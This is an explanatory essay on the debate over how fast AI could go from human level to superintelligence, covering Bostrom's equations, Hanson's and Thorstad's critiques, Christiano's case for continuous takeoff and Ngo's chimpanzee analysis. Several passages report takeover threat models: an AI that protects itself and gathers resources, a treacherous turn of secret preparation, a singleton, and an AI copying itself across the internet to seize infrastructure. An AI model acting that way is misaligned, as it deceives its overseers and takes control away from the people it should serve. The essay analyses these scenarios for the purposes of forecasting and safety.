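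Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The argument provides some evidence against progress stalling below human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where evolution has left no record.

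Enrico Fermi, who led the Chicago experiment, understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood thinking well enough to make a comparable prediction about AI. He didn't expect anyone to work out when an intelligence explosion would occur, but he hoped it might be possible to find out whether returns would be high enough to sustain one. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as an equation and say which historical facts would refute it.

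This was a big change from 2008, when he refused to put numbers on takeoff, and it was close to what Hanson had been asking for since 1998. But the report mostly left the equations as an open problem for others.

### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they take to get from the "human baseline" to "strong superintelligence". The human baseline is the ability of one representative adult with the information and tools available in 2014. Strong superintelligence vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity.

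| Takeoff | Duration | What people have time to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different responses, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions and tools, but not develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans they made beforehand, at most |

(Weeks are missing from the table, but in the following chapter Bostrom counted them as fast.)

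Bostrom conceded that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff had ever happened outside myth and religion. The agricultural and industrial revolutions took far longer. He nevertheless thought a slow takeoff improbable, and gave his reasons in terms of a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort produces little gain. Grace points out in *Superintelligence 6* that the equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on what happens to effort and recalcitrance once AI reaches human level.

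### Why recalcitrance could be low

Bostrom thought improving an AI might become easier around human level, even though people naturally assume the later steps are harder. A brain emulation is the clearest example. Building the first one may take hundreds of scanning machines, but its owners can then improve it by adjusting software.

For other kinds of AI, Bostrom imagined that progress might be held up by the lack of one key insight. Once somebody found it, the AI could go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this "grossly implausible" given sixty years of slow but steady progress in AI. Thorstad objects more mildly that Bostrom had shown such an insight was possible but had given no evidence that it was likely.

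Bostrom also described an AI with two parts, a set of specialised tricks and a general reasoner, which uses whichever works better. Suppose the tricks score 50, while the reasoner starts at 1 and doubles every month. The AI scores 50 for the first five months and seems to be stuck, then scores 64 in the sixth month and 1,024 in the tenth. As a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out, recalcitrance in this example only looked high from outside. Developers who tested the reasoner separately would have had months of warning.

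He borrowed another argument of this kind from Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein may be almost next to each other, even though people think of them as far apart. An AI could therefore seem stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in about a month. That follows only if the AI moves along the scale at a steady pace and the human range is that narrow, and nobody could measure either.

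Bostrom's other reasons concern resources that a new AI could use immediately, which he called overhangs. An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer could master everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks. If it ran on an ordinary PC, its owners could run thousands of copies for about a million dollars.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers did go on to train language models on huge amounts of text long before the models were anywhere near human level, so they had used up most of this overhang of unread text before it could have caused a takeoff. Bostrom noticed the equivalent problem with hardware. If the first human-level AI already needs an expensive supercomputer, its owners can't cheaply make it a thousand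 times bigger.

### Effort and the crossover

Bostrom had better reasons for expecting optimization power to rise. People would work harder on an AI that had just reached human level, and investors would pay for more researchers and computers. Later the AI would reach what he called the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each increase in its ability would also increase the effort going into the next improvement.

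Grace doubted that the crossover would be close. In *Superintelligence 6* she imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google doesn't get close to the crossover until its products do most of its employees' work. Grace didn't think Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff held, largely because he had not shown that rapid progress at human level would lead either to an explosion or to an early crossover.

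Bostrom worked through two cases to show what could happen after the crossover. In one, recalcitrance is constant and the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I* / *k*

where *k* is a constant. The solution is *I* = *A*eᵗᐟᵏ, with *A* as the starting intelligence, so growth is exponential. The AI becomes a thousand times as intelligent after 6.9*k*. If *k* is an hour, this takes an afternoon. If *k* is ten years, it takes 69 years. Bostrom suggested that an AI working on its own software might double in mere seconds, but the equation works equally well for any value of *k*.

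In the other case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Before the AI can contribute much, people supply a constant amount of effort *c*, and the system doubles every 18 months. Bostrom thought this was roughly what Moore's law and better software had achieved. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. Once the AI adds its own effort,

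d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so the total effort is twice what it was at the start. If *x* is the AI's intelligence as a multiple of its intelligence at the crossover, the number of months it takes to get there is

*t* = 18 × log₂(2*x* / (1 + *x*))

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18.

The table compares these cases with one that Bostrom didn't work out, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. All three start at the same pace.

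| Intelligence since the crossover | Recalcitrance falls | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 18 months | 3.2 years |
| 8 times | 15 months | 27 months | 7.6 years |
| 32 times | 17 months | 3.8 years | 34 years |
| 1,024 times | Just under 18 months | 7.5 years | About 1,100 years |

The AI improves itself in every column, but the results range from an explosion to eleven centuries of slow progress. The three cases are still less than six months apart at the first doubling, so it gives little indication of which column we are in.

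Even the most explosive column is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. It closely resembles the accelerating curve from the first section and has no jump. For a takeoff to last only hours or days, the AI has to be improving much more often than once every 18 months by the time it reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought it might be, mainly because of the possible overhangs. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, which he didn't rule out.

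### What depends on a fast takeoff

Bostrom cared about the speed of takeoff mostly because it affected whether one project could finish before its rivals started. He looked at six technologies that the great powers had raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The gaps between the leader and the nearest follower were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If takeoff lasts a few days, a project with even a one-month lead will finish before any other starts, but if it lasts for decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

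In a moderate takeoff, one project might take off alone or several might do so at once. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader who is six months ahead finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap.

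He knew that followers can catch up by copying, but he thought this might stop working if they fell too far behind, just as a cyclist too far behind the rider in front gets no shelter from the wind. A project run by an AI might also keep its secrets better, since an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

The winner could then shut down its rivals and form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. If it were an AI, the future would depend almost entirely on its goals. Bostrom argued separately that an AI could have almost any goal however intelligent it was, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Neither claim depends on the speed of takeoff, but the danger from a badly designed AI depends on whether it has rivals. Law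 enforcement could probably handle such an AI if it had a thousand equally capable rivals, but an AI with no rivals might control law enforcement itself.

The treacherous turn depends on speed to a lesser degree. In the takeover scenario that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, the AI begins its secret preparations only after an intelligence explosion has put it far ahead of everyone. A fast takeoff helps the AI because there are no earlier failures to serve as a warning and no other AI is good enough to catch it. In a slow takeoff an AI could still hide what it wanted, but it would have to do so for longer and from better-equipped observers. (Later readers, including Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel, examined how much else in the book depends on a sudden takeoff.)

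### What AI researchers expected

While Bostrom was working on the book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed AI researchers about some of these questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that such AI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty years.

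| Median answer | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |
| The most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |

These researchers expected human-level AI within decades but doubted that it would then improve rapidly. Thorstad notes that the median answer in the most-cited group was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

The question also covered more than hard takeoff, so the answers overstate support for it. Someone who expected takeoff to last eighteen months would have given a high probability for two years, as would someone who expected it to last an afternoon. The question also asked about surpassing every human in most professions, which is a much lower bar than surpassing all of humanity combined. If the typical answer for that lower bar within two years was 5%, it would presumably have been lower still for Bostrom's full takeoff within days.

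The sample has obvious problems because only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, including 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers. Many of the other respondents were attending conferences on artificial general intelligence, which may be why the combined figures are higher. But AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found something similar among machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. It defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than the earlier survey did, as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so AI would need to improve less after reaching it.

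Hard takeoff was the default among the small group of people who had spent the most time writing about how AI could go catastrophically wrong, but never among AI researchers in general.

### Can one project outgrow the world?

Hanson responded to *Superintelligence* with a 2014 blog post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He was puzzled that almost no reviewers had mentioned the objection to locality he had raised against Yudkowsky in 2008. He still wanted to know how one small project could become better at improving software than everyone else combined.

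Hanson thought of intelligence as a large collection of mental modules, each good at a few things. A system that innovates well in general would need thousands of good modules, so a project would have to improve thousands of things at once to pull ahead. Better software makes it easier to write more software outside the project as well as inside it. The project would also have to choose between selling its improvements, which shares its advantage, and keeping them secret, which gives up the revenue it needs to grow. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had also never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

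He compared Bostrom's scenario to one that somebody in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. In it, a blacksmith forges an industry, carries it to the town square and orders everyone to bow down.

Bostrom's graph shows human and civilization-wide ability as flat lines because he defined them as fixed at their 2014 level. Hanson misread the flat lines to mean that the rest of the world hardly improves during the takeoff. Correcting this mistake helps Hanson's argument more than it hurts it. An AI that surpasses the civilization of 2014 has not necessarily surpassed the civilization around it, which may have AI of its own. If the rest of the world is by then ten times as capable as in 2014, an AI that has just passed the 2014 level is only about a tenth as capable as the rest of the world.

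Bostrom's best answer is the crossover, the point at which a project starts to depend mostly on its own AI instead of the same researchers and tools as everyone else. After that, a lead of a few months can quickly become enormous. This explains how a leading project could stay ahead, but not how a small one could reach the crossover first. The answer fits a company with a large share of the world's best chips and researchers much better than it fits the tiny project Hanson described.

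Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, changed his mind over similar questions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he recalls that he had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, partly out of respect and without thinking much about the details. In early 2014 a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits AI. After reading more of the technical literature, Tomasik came to think that a soft takeoff was more likely.

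Several of Tomasik's reasons come from how AI works in practice. Nearly all progress had come in tiny steps, and data tended to matter more than clever algorithms. Even a perfect algorithm might not help. A theoretical one called AIXI is optimal in principle but needs far too much computation for anyone to use. Tomasik was also fairly convinced by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to improve itself on its own would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people. It would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needs, as ambitious people generally do.

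Tomasik suspected that even human evolution was a soft takeoff, because no child was ever vastly more intelligent than its parents. This is good evidence that large changes can happen through small steps. But each of those steps took a human generation, and an AI might complete a similar step in a day.

Tomasik thought a soft takeoff could still be dangerous. A merely human-level AI, he wrote, might be able to spread copies of itself over the internet and take control of human infrastructure: "No 'foom' is required." He also expected a single power to end up in charge eventually, since computers, unlike human kings, can reprogram their subordinates to be loyal. The practical question for him was who would control the outcome. Trying to influence a few developers makes sense in a hard takeoff, while laws, institutions and people with no technical training matter much more in a soft one.

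### Thorstad and the growth assumptions

The most thorough critique of Bostrom's growth argument appeared ten years after the book, when most of the debate had moved on. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, was willing to assume that AI would reach human level, but he questioned whether it could then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was thousands of times as intelligent as a person.

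Thorstad begins by arguing that growth like this would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. He then gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down. Ideas usually get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and both energy and the size of atoms limit what chips can do. He also warns against extending curves that reach infinity. In 1960, researchers fitted such a curve to the world's population, and it predicted an infinite population in 2026.

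Thorstad then examines Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, which relied on the claim that chips had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, so eighteen times the effort was adding three million times as many transistors to a chip each year. Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. Measured in transistors, it fell by a factor of about 160,000, a smaller fall than Bostrom assumed but still enough to produce an explosion in his equation.

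Thorstad's conclusion depends on another of his points, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold and no intelligence explosion follows.

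Much therefore depends on how one measures intelligence. Thorstad said that nobody had found a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and invited his opponents to find one. At least one candidate now exists, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been growing exponentially. More hardware also lets a project run more copies of an AI, which adds to the research effort even if no copy gets smarter. Whether the added effort can outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on the returns to that effort, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, and economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate those returns.

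Thorstad's target is also quite demanding, since he asks for growth that continues through several orders of magnitude. A shorter burst could still cause most of the trouble. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could compress decades of progress into years, which would give human institutions far less time to respond than they were designed for. Even if growth then levelled off, as the world's population is expected to do, it could already have been much too fast for those institutions.

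## The case for continuous takeoff, 2015 to 2020

In the years after *Superintelligence*, deep learning became the main method in AI. A deep learning system is a large neural network that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. It usually improves as its developers give it more data and computing power, mostly in small steps. Between 2014 and 2018, for example, image generators called generative adversarial networks went from producing smudged grey faces to producing faces that could pass for photographs. Each group made minor changes to the last group's method and used more computing power, and no single project pulled far ahead of the others.

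People who built such systems also began to work on safety. In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes faults such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its goal covers only cleaning. Research like this makes most sense if dangerous AI will resemble AI that people can already study. Christiano, one of the six, soon joined OpenAI. In February 2018 he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, the essay that probably did most to persuade safety researchers that takeoff would be continuous.

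### AlphaGo Zero

A few months before the essay, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI programs that played Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In October 2017 DeepMind published a new version, AlphaGo Zero. After three days of training, it beat an earlier version by 100 games to none, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

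The earlier AlphaGo had one neural network that predicted good moves and another that evaluated positions, and it started by learning from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and started with only the rules. In each position, the program looked ahead and usually found better moves than the network had first predicted. It then adjusted the network to predict those moves without looking ahead. The improved network also made looking ahead work better, and the program could repeat the process.

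In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's design, but AlphaGo Zero played better without the centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected progress in any field to depend on components from many firms, but one laboratory was far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that the contest was no longer interesting. They did this without redesigning themselves, so he concluded that something resembling foom didn't require self-improvement. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

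Hanson replied that he had never doubted that AI could improve rapidly at narrow tasks. Computers have long been far better than people at sorting lists, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, beats human judgement at many predictions. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, powerful tool. He asked whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He thought most of those tasks need complicated combinations of tools, so the team that found the last simple tool still couldn't outgrow everyone else. He added that AI had progressed slowly when averaged over all tasks, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries, an estimate that now looks much too long.

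AlphaGo Zero's fast progress at Go could not settle whether takeoff would be hard or continuous, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won. Nobody can run a company millions of times to learn which decisions lead to bankruptcy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had learned in three days what took humans centuries.

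Readers of the exchange asked what better evidence would look like, and one suggested long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Language models soon provided some. GPT-3, from 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2, from 2019, but over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. Its improvement over GPT-2 supports Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can achieve a lot. It is weaker evidence for a sudden, local takeoff, because it came from a large increase in spending that other companies could see and copy. Other companies could also copy AlphaGo Zero. Within seven months, Facebook had built its own version, beaten professional players with it and released the code.

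It is also unclear how far AlphaGo was ahead of its trend. Several experts had thought a win over top professionals was ten years away, but in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. DeepMind also put far more money and staff into Go than anyone had before. If a jump in spending caused the jump in playing strength, we should expect similar jumps mainly in neglected fields, and human-level AI was unlikely to stay neglected.

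### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano based his case for continuous takeoff on the idea that people rarely build the best version of something first. The argument has four steps:

1. For almost any product, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version than to work out how to make the product itself.
2. If many people want the product and the worse version is nearly as good, somebody will make the worse version first.
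3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still transform the world. Economic growth would be almost as fast, and its owners' military power almost as great.
4. So when incredibly powerful AI arrives, the world will already have changed enormously.

He made the same argument in financial terms. Suppose it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, because its owners would earn absurd profits for six months.

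Christiano thought the word "slow" misled people about this view. If two forecasters agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff expects AI to have *more* effect in the years before then, while the other expects those years to look fairly normal. He thought many safety researchers were planning for a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He wanted them to plan for a world in which everything was already going crazy. He knew that many of them strongly disagreed, and wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the post announcing the essay, that he didn't feel he really understood their view.

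The third step is the weakest. A translation program that gets 95% of sentences right is very useful, but a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river is useless. Which of these AI resembles more depends partly on whether people can finish the work it leaves undone. If they can, an AI that does four-fifths of a job saves most of the labour. But for a task that humans can't do or check, such as running a factory at a thousand times human speed, the last fifth might be worth more than the rest. Yudkowsky attacked this step hardest when he replied to the essay in 2021.

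The second step assumes that many people are working to improve AI. A small group can leap ahead in a field that everyone else ignores, as the Wright brothers did. Christiano expected investors and governments to see powerful AI coming and spend heavily on it, which would leave few easy improvements undiscovered. This was a forecast at the time, when OpenAI was a small non-profit. The very large investments in AI came several years later.

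### The four-year doubling

Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without it, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubles in one year, it has normally also doubled over the four years ending with that year. One early reader read it that way and thought the condition was true by definition.

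A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output usually grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. The table applies the definition to four invented paths, counting by calendar year.

| Path | Growth of world output in successive years | Is takeoff slow by Christiano's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration | 4%, 7%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 80%, 130% | Yes. Output grows 2.6-fold in years 3 to 6, and first doubles within a year in year 8 |
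| Sudden break | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3,000% | No. Output grows by only 13% in the four years before the break |
| Steep acceleration | 3%, 3%, 12%, 48%, 192% | No. Output grows by 76% in the first four years, which isn't quite enough |
| Late jump | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 3,000% | Yes. Output doubles in the first four years |

Christiano had the first two paths in mind. He described fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

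The third and fourth paths show that the definition doesn't quite measure continuity. On the third path, growth quadruples every year. A long series of systems, each slightly better than the last, could produce this growth, but it still counts as fast because it happens too quickly. The fourth path ends with an enormous jump but counts as slow because AI had already been changing the economy for four years. The definition mostly tests whether the world gets a few years of obvious, large-scale warning, which is useful to know but different from whether AI progress contains a jump.

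Economic output can also lag behind what AI can do. Laws, habits and slow construction might keep AI out of most of the economy while it does remarkable things in laboratories. Observers would then get plenty of warning from the technology, but takeoff would still count as fast when measured by output.

Christiano expected the process to take "only a few years", and on the first path economic growth rises from 30% to 130% in three years. Bostrom would have called this a moderate takeoff, since his slow category begins at decades, but the match is rough because Bostrom timed the growth of the AI's ability and Christiano timed the growth of the economy. One reader complained that "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been walking around for decades.

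Christiano's forecast also differs from Hanson's, although both relied on economic history. Hanson saw a few long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt changes, while Christiano saw one curve on which growth keeps speeding up. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits such a curve, a hyperbola, even though the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia. In Christiano's view, AI is the next stage on this curve, with faster growth than the stages before it.

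*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance several years after writing the essay.

### Feedback, missing ingredients and thresholds

On 23 February 2018, the day before Christiano's essay appeared, AI Impacts published a review of the reasons people had given to expect a jump. Its researchers found none of them convincing but considered the question open. They addressed many of the same arguments as Christiano, often with similar answers.

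The oldest of these arguments was recursive self-improvement. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Bostrom's own equation shows how this might happen. In the case where recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the AI) falls, the AI's share of the research effort doubles every 18 months. That share takes about three and a half years to grow from 10% to half, and at 10%, progress is already 11% faster than it would be with people alone. So even the most explosive of those cases would take years to build up, provided that AI was improving at an ordinary pace to begin with.

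One reader of the essay still felt that self-improvement should change the shape of the curve. Another asked where the change would come from, and gave the example of an AI that realises it runs on Google's chips and starts designing better ones. By the time any AI can do that, this reader argued, people will already be using slightly less general AI to improve those chips as much as they can.

AI Impacts argued instead that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. This is a reason to doubt the explosion itself, whereas Christiano thought growth would keep accelerating and become extremely fast, and denied only that it would start with a sudden jump.

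Others expected a jump because they thought, as Bostrom had suggested, that AI might be missing one crucial ingredient. Christiano called this ingredient the "secret sauce" and thought few technologies had developed this way. He also thought AI in particular had depended rather little on key insights, and he saw no reason for that to change. He asked those who disagreed to name their best historical examples for discussion.

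A reader suggested a possible mechanism for sudden progress: researchers sometimes find an algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, which suddenly makes hopeless tasks easy. Christiano replied that one economically important case in which this sped up typical problems a hundredfold would change his view a bit. The reader knew of only one such speedup, in unpublished academic work that was unlikely to be commercially useful. One reader's failure to think of an economically important example is only weak evidence that there are none.

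AI Impacts considered the possibility that intelligence is one simple algorithm. If researchers haven't found it yet, finding it might cause a jump in AI progress. But few of the many simple things people have invented caused jumps, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even for a simple invention. If researchers have already found the algorithm, and it is deep learning, then they mainly need enough hardware, which people build gradually.

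A subtler argument is that there may be a threshold of generality, which Christiano called universality, above which a mind could keep learning until it mastered anything and below which it would eventually get stuck. Humans would be just above the threshold and chimpanzees just below. AI's ability might then rise sharply as soon as it crossed the threshold.

Christiano thought this pictured early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap slowly shrinks. But AI developers can choose what to give up. If universality is very valuable, they will accept a system that is slow, expensive or bad at many things to get it. The first universal AI would then be weak, and crossing the threshold would make little immediate difference. He also believed that researchers could already build a universal AI if they tried, but that nobody had because it would be uselessly slow. He didn't have space to defend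 that claim, and he said his case didn't rest on it.

One argument for hard takeoff started from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could immediately run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts compared this to releasing a new audio player. The player can spread to millions of computers very quickly, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. By the same reasoning, copying an AI could enlarge an existing jump in capability but couldn't create one.

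Progress might also jump when AI takes over the last human step in a process. Suppose an AI can draft a contract in one minute and a lawyer takes an hour to check it. Removing the lawyer makes the process 61 times as fast at once. Christiano expected that by then people would be making only modest improvements to the output. A firm in a hurry would skip the check long before the AI was perfect and accept a few more mistakes. That seems right for many kinds of work, but much less so where a mistake would be very serious or the law requires a human signature.

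Christiano admitted that he didn't understand the argument that comprehension "clicks", taking a mind from understanding very little to understanding almost everything. One reader, who identified strongly with the idea of a click, found Christiano's essay less convincing than he had expected and became more inclined to believe in a jump. Christiano replied that people who already know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

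Almost all of the replies depend on the assumption that a slightly worse AI already exists and that people have good reason to use it, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Under that assumption, the feedback loop starts gradually, copies of a new AI replace systems that are nearly as good, and removing the last human step makes little difference. Most of the replies fail if the assumption is false.

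### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution had already produced general intelligence once, apparently with a jump in ability. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species' brains have the same general plan, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet human technology has gone far beyond the sticks chimpanzees use to fish for termites, and has taken people to the Moon. Because a modest change in brain design seems to have led to such an enormous change in ability, AI researchers might see a similar jump on the way to human-level intelligence.

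Christiano replied, in a passage *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the things humans excel at. A chimpanzee's reproductive success hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so evolution could leave simple improvements to those abilities unmade for millions of years. When circumstances changed and the abilities began to help with reproduction, evolution quickly made those improvements.

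*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had ignored sales for so long.

Christiano argued that evolution could fail to select for the skills that let a species take over the planet, even though evolution always selects for fitness and taking over the planet is about as fit as a species can get. His first reason was that evolution can't look ahead to see which skills will matter to an animal's distant descendants. His second was that it acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Somebody who teaches a useful skill to the whole tribe, for example, gains little over the rest of the tribe.

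He concluded that a process makes steady progress on whatever it is optimising but may make sudden progress on other things. AI companies optimise for usefulness, so usefulness should grow steadily. AI Impacts infers that if somebody had bred animals for human-like success from the start, they could probably have produced one with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was recognisably human-like, only less capable.

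Another argument for a jump is that adding hardware brings disproportionate gains, as the larger human brain suggests. AI Impacts answered that if this is true, developers will discover it early and will already be using enormous amounts of hardware when they reach human level. A jump could happen only if the opportunity to make such gains appeared suddenly.

A reader asked about differences between people, since John von Neumann was vastly better at mathematics and technology than others with brains of roughly the same size. Christiano thought his earlier reply applied here too, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did with chimpanzees. He then tried to estimate the size of the gap from how much people vary in running speed. Someone four standard deviations above the average would be about 50% faster, and the world land speed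 record had typically taken about eight years to rise by that much. If information technology improves ten times as fast as cars, AI might go from the level of an ordinary person to von Neumann's in under ten months. Christiano noticed that this seemed to undermine his point and said he no longer found the analogy very good, but he included the numbers because they had surprised him.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, disappointed that so few people had engaged with something so influential. He concentrated on culture, the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it, and split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is that humans will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to AI. Ngo gave the first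 claim a 50% chance and the second 30%, but stressed that these numbers were very rough. If both claims must be true for the reply to hold, and they are independent, the reply has a 15% chance of being right as it stands.

On the first claim, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture.

| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most | What it suggests about AI |
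|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't much use to animals that lack other mental and social skills | 40% | Culture can suddenly become valuable as those skills improve, which supports a jump |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it | 45% | Evolution missed an opportunity, as Christiano argued |
| Culture is too complicated for animals that lack those skills | 15% | Once an AI has the underlying skills, adding others could be quick, which also supports a jump |

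The first explanation draws on experiments on copying. If each animal has a 90% chance of correctly copying a skill from the one before, the skill passes through about ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. So steady improvement in copying may bring almost no benefit for a long time and then a large, nearly sudden one, even if evolution has been selecting for the right thing all along.

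In the second explanation, the obstacle is that culture requires cooperation. Speech is useful only if someone listens, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives, and Ngo wondered why culture hadn't started the same way if it was so useful. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could easily imagine chimpanzees acquiring cultural skills after a few thousand years of deliberate breeding.

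One reader replied to Ngo's post that simple changes to chimpanzees must have been possible, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. On this view, only the second claim is in dispute.

Ngo had several reasons to think that researchers might overlook something as important as what evolution had missed. They had done so before, when most of the field dismissed the approach that later became deep learning after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book critical of simple neural networks, in 1969. He also doubted that anybody who had never seen a culture would have predicted how useful it would be for chimpanzees to learn from one another.

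Ngo thought AI differed from most technologies because optimisation algorithms do much of the designing. Developers choose a goal and a general structure, and the training process fills in details that nobody fully understands. He concluded that researchers' intuitions about what to try next have little connection with what makes the network work, so they can easily miss something. He also thought they might be unable to train for the ability they want, and have to train for something easier to measure and hope that it generalises, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. They would then be in nearly the same position as evolution, where selection for one trait can produce another.

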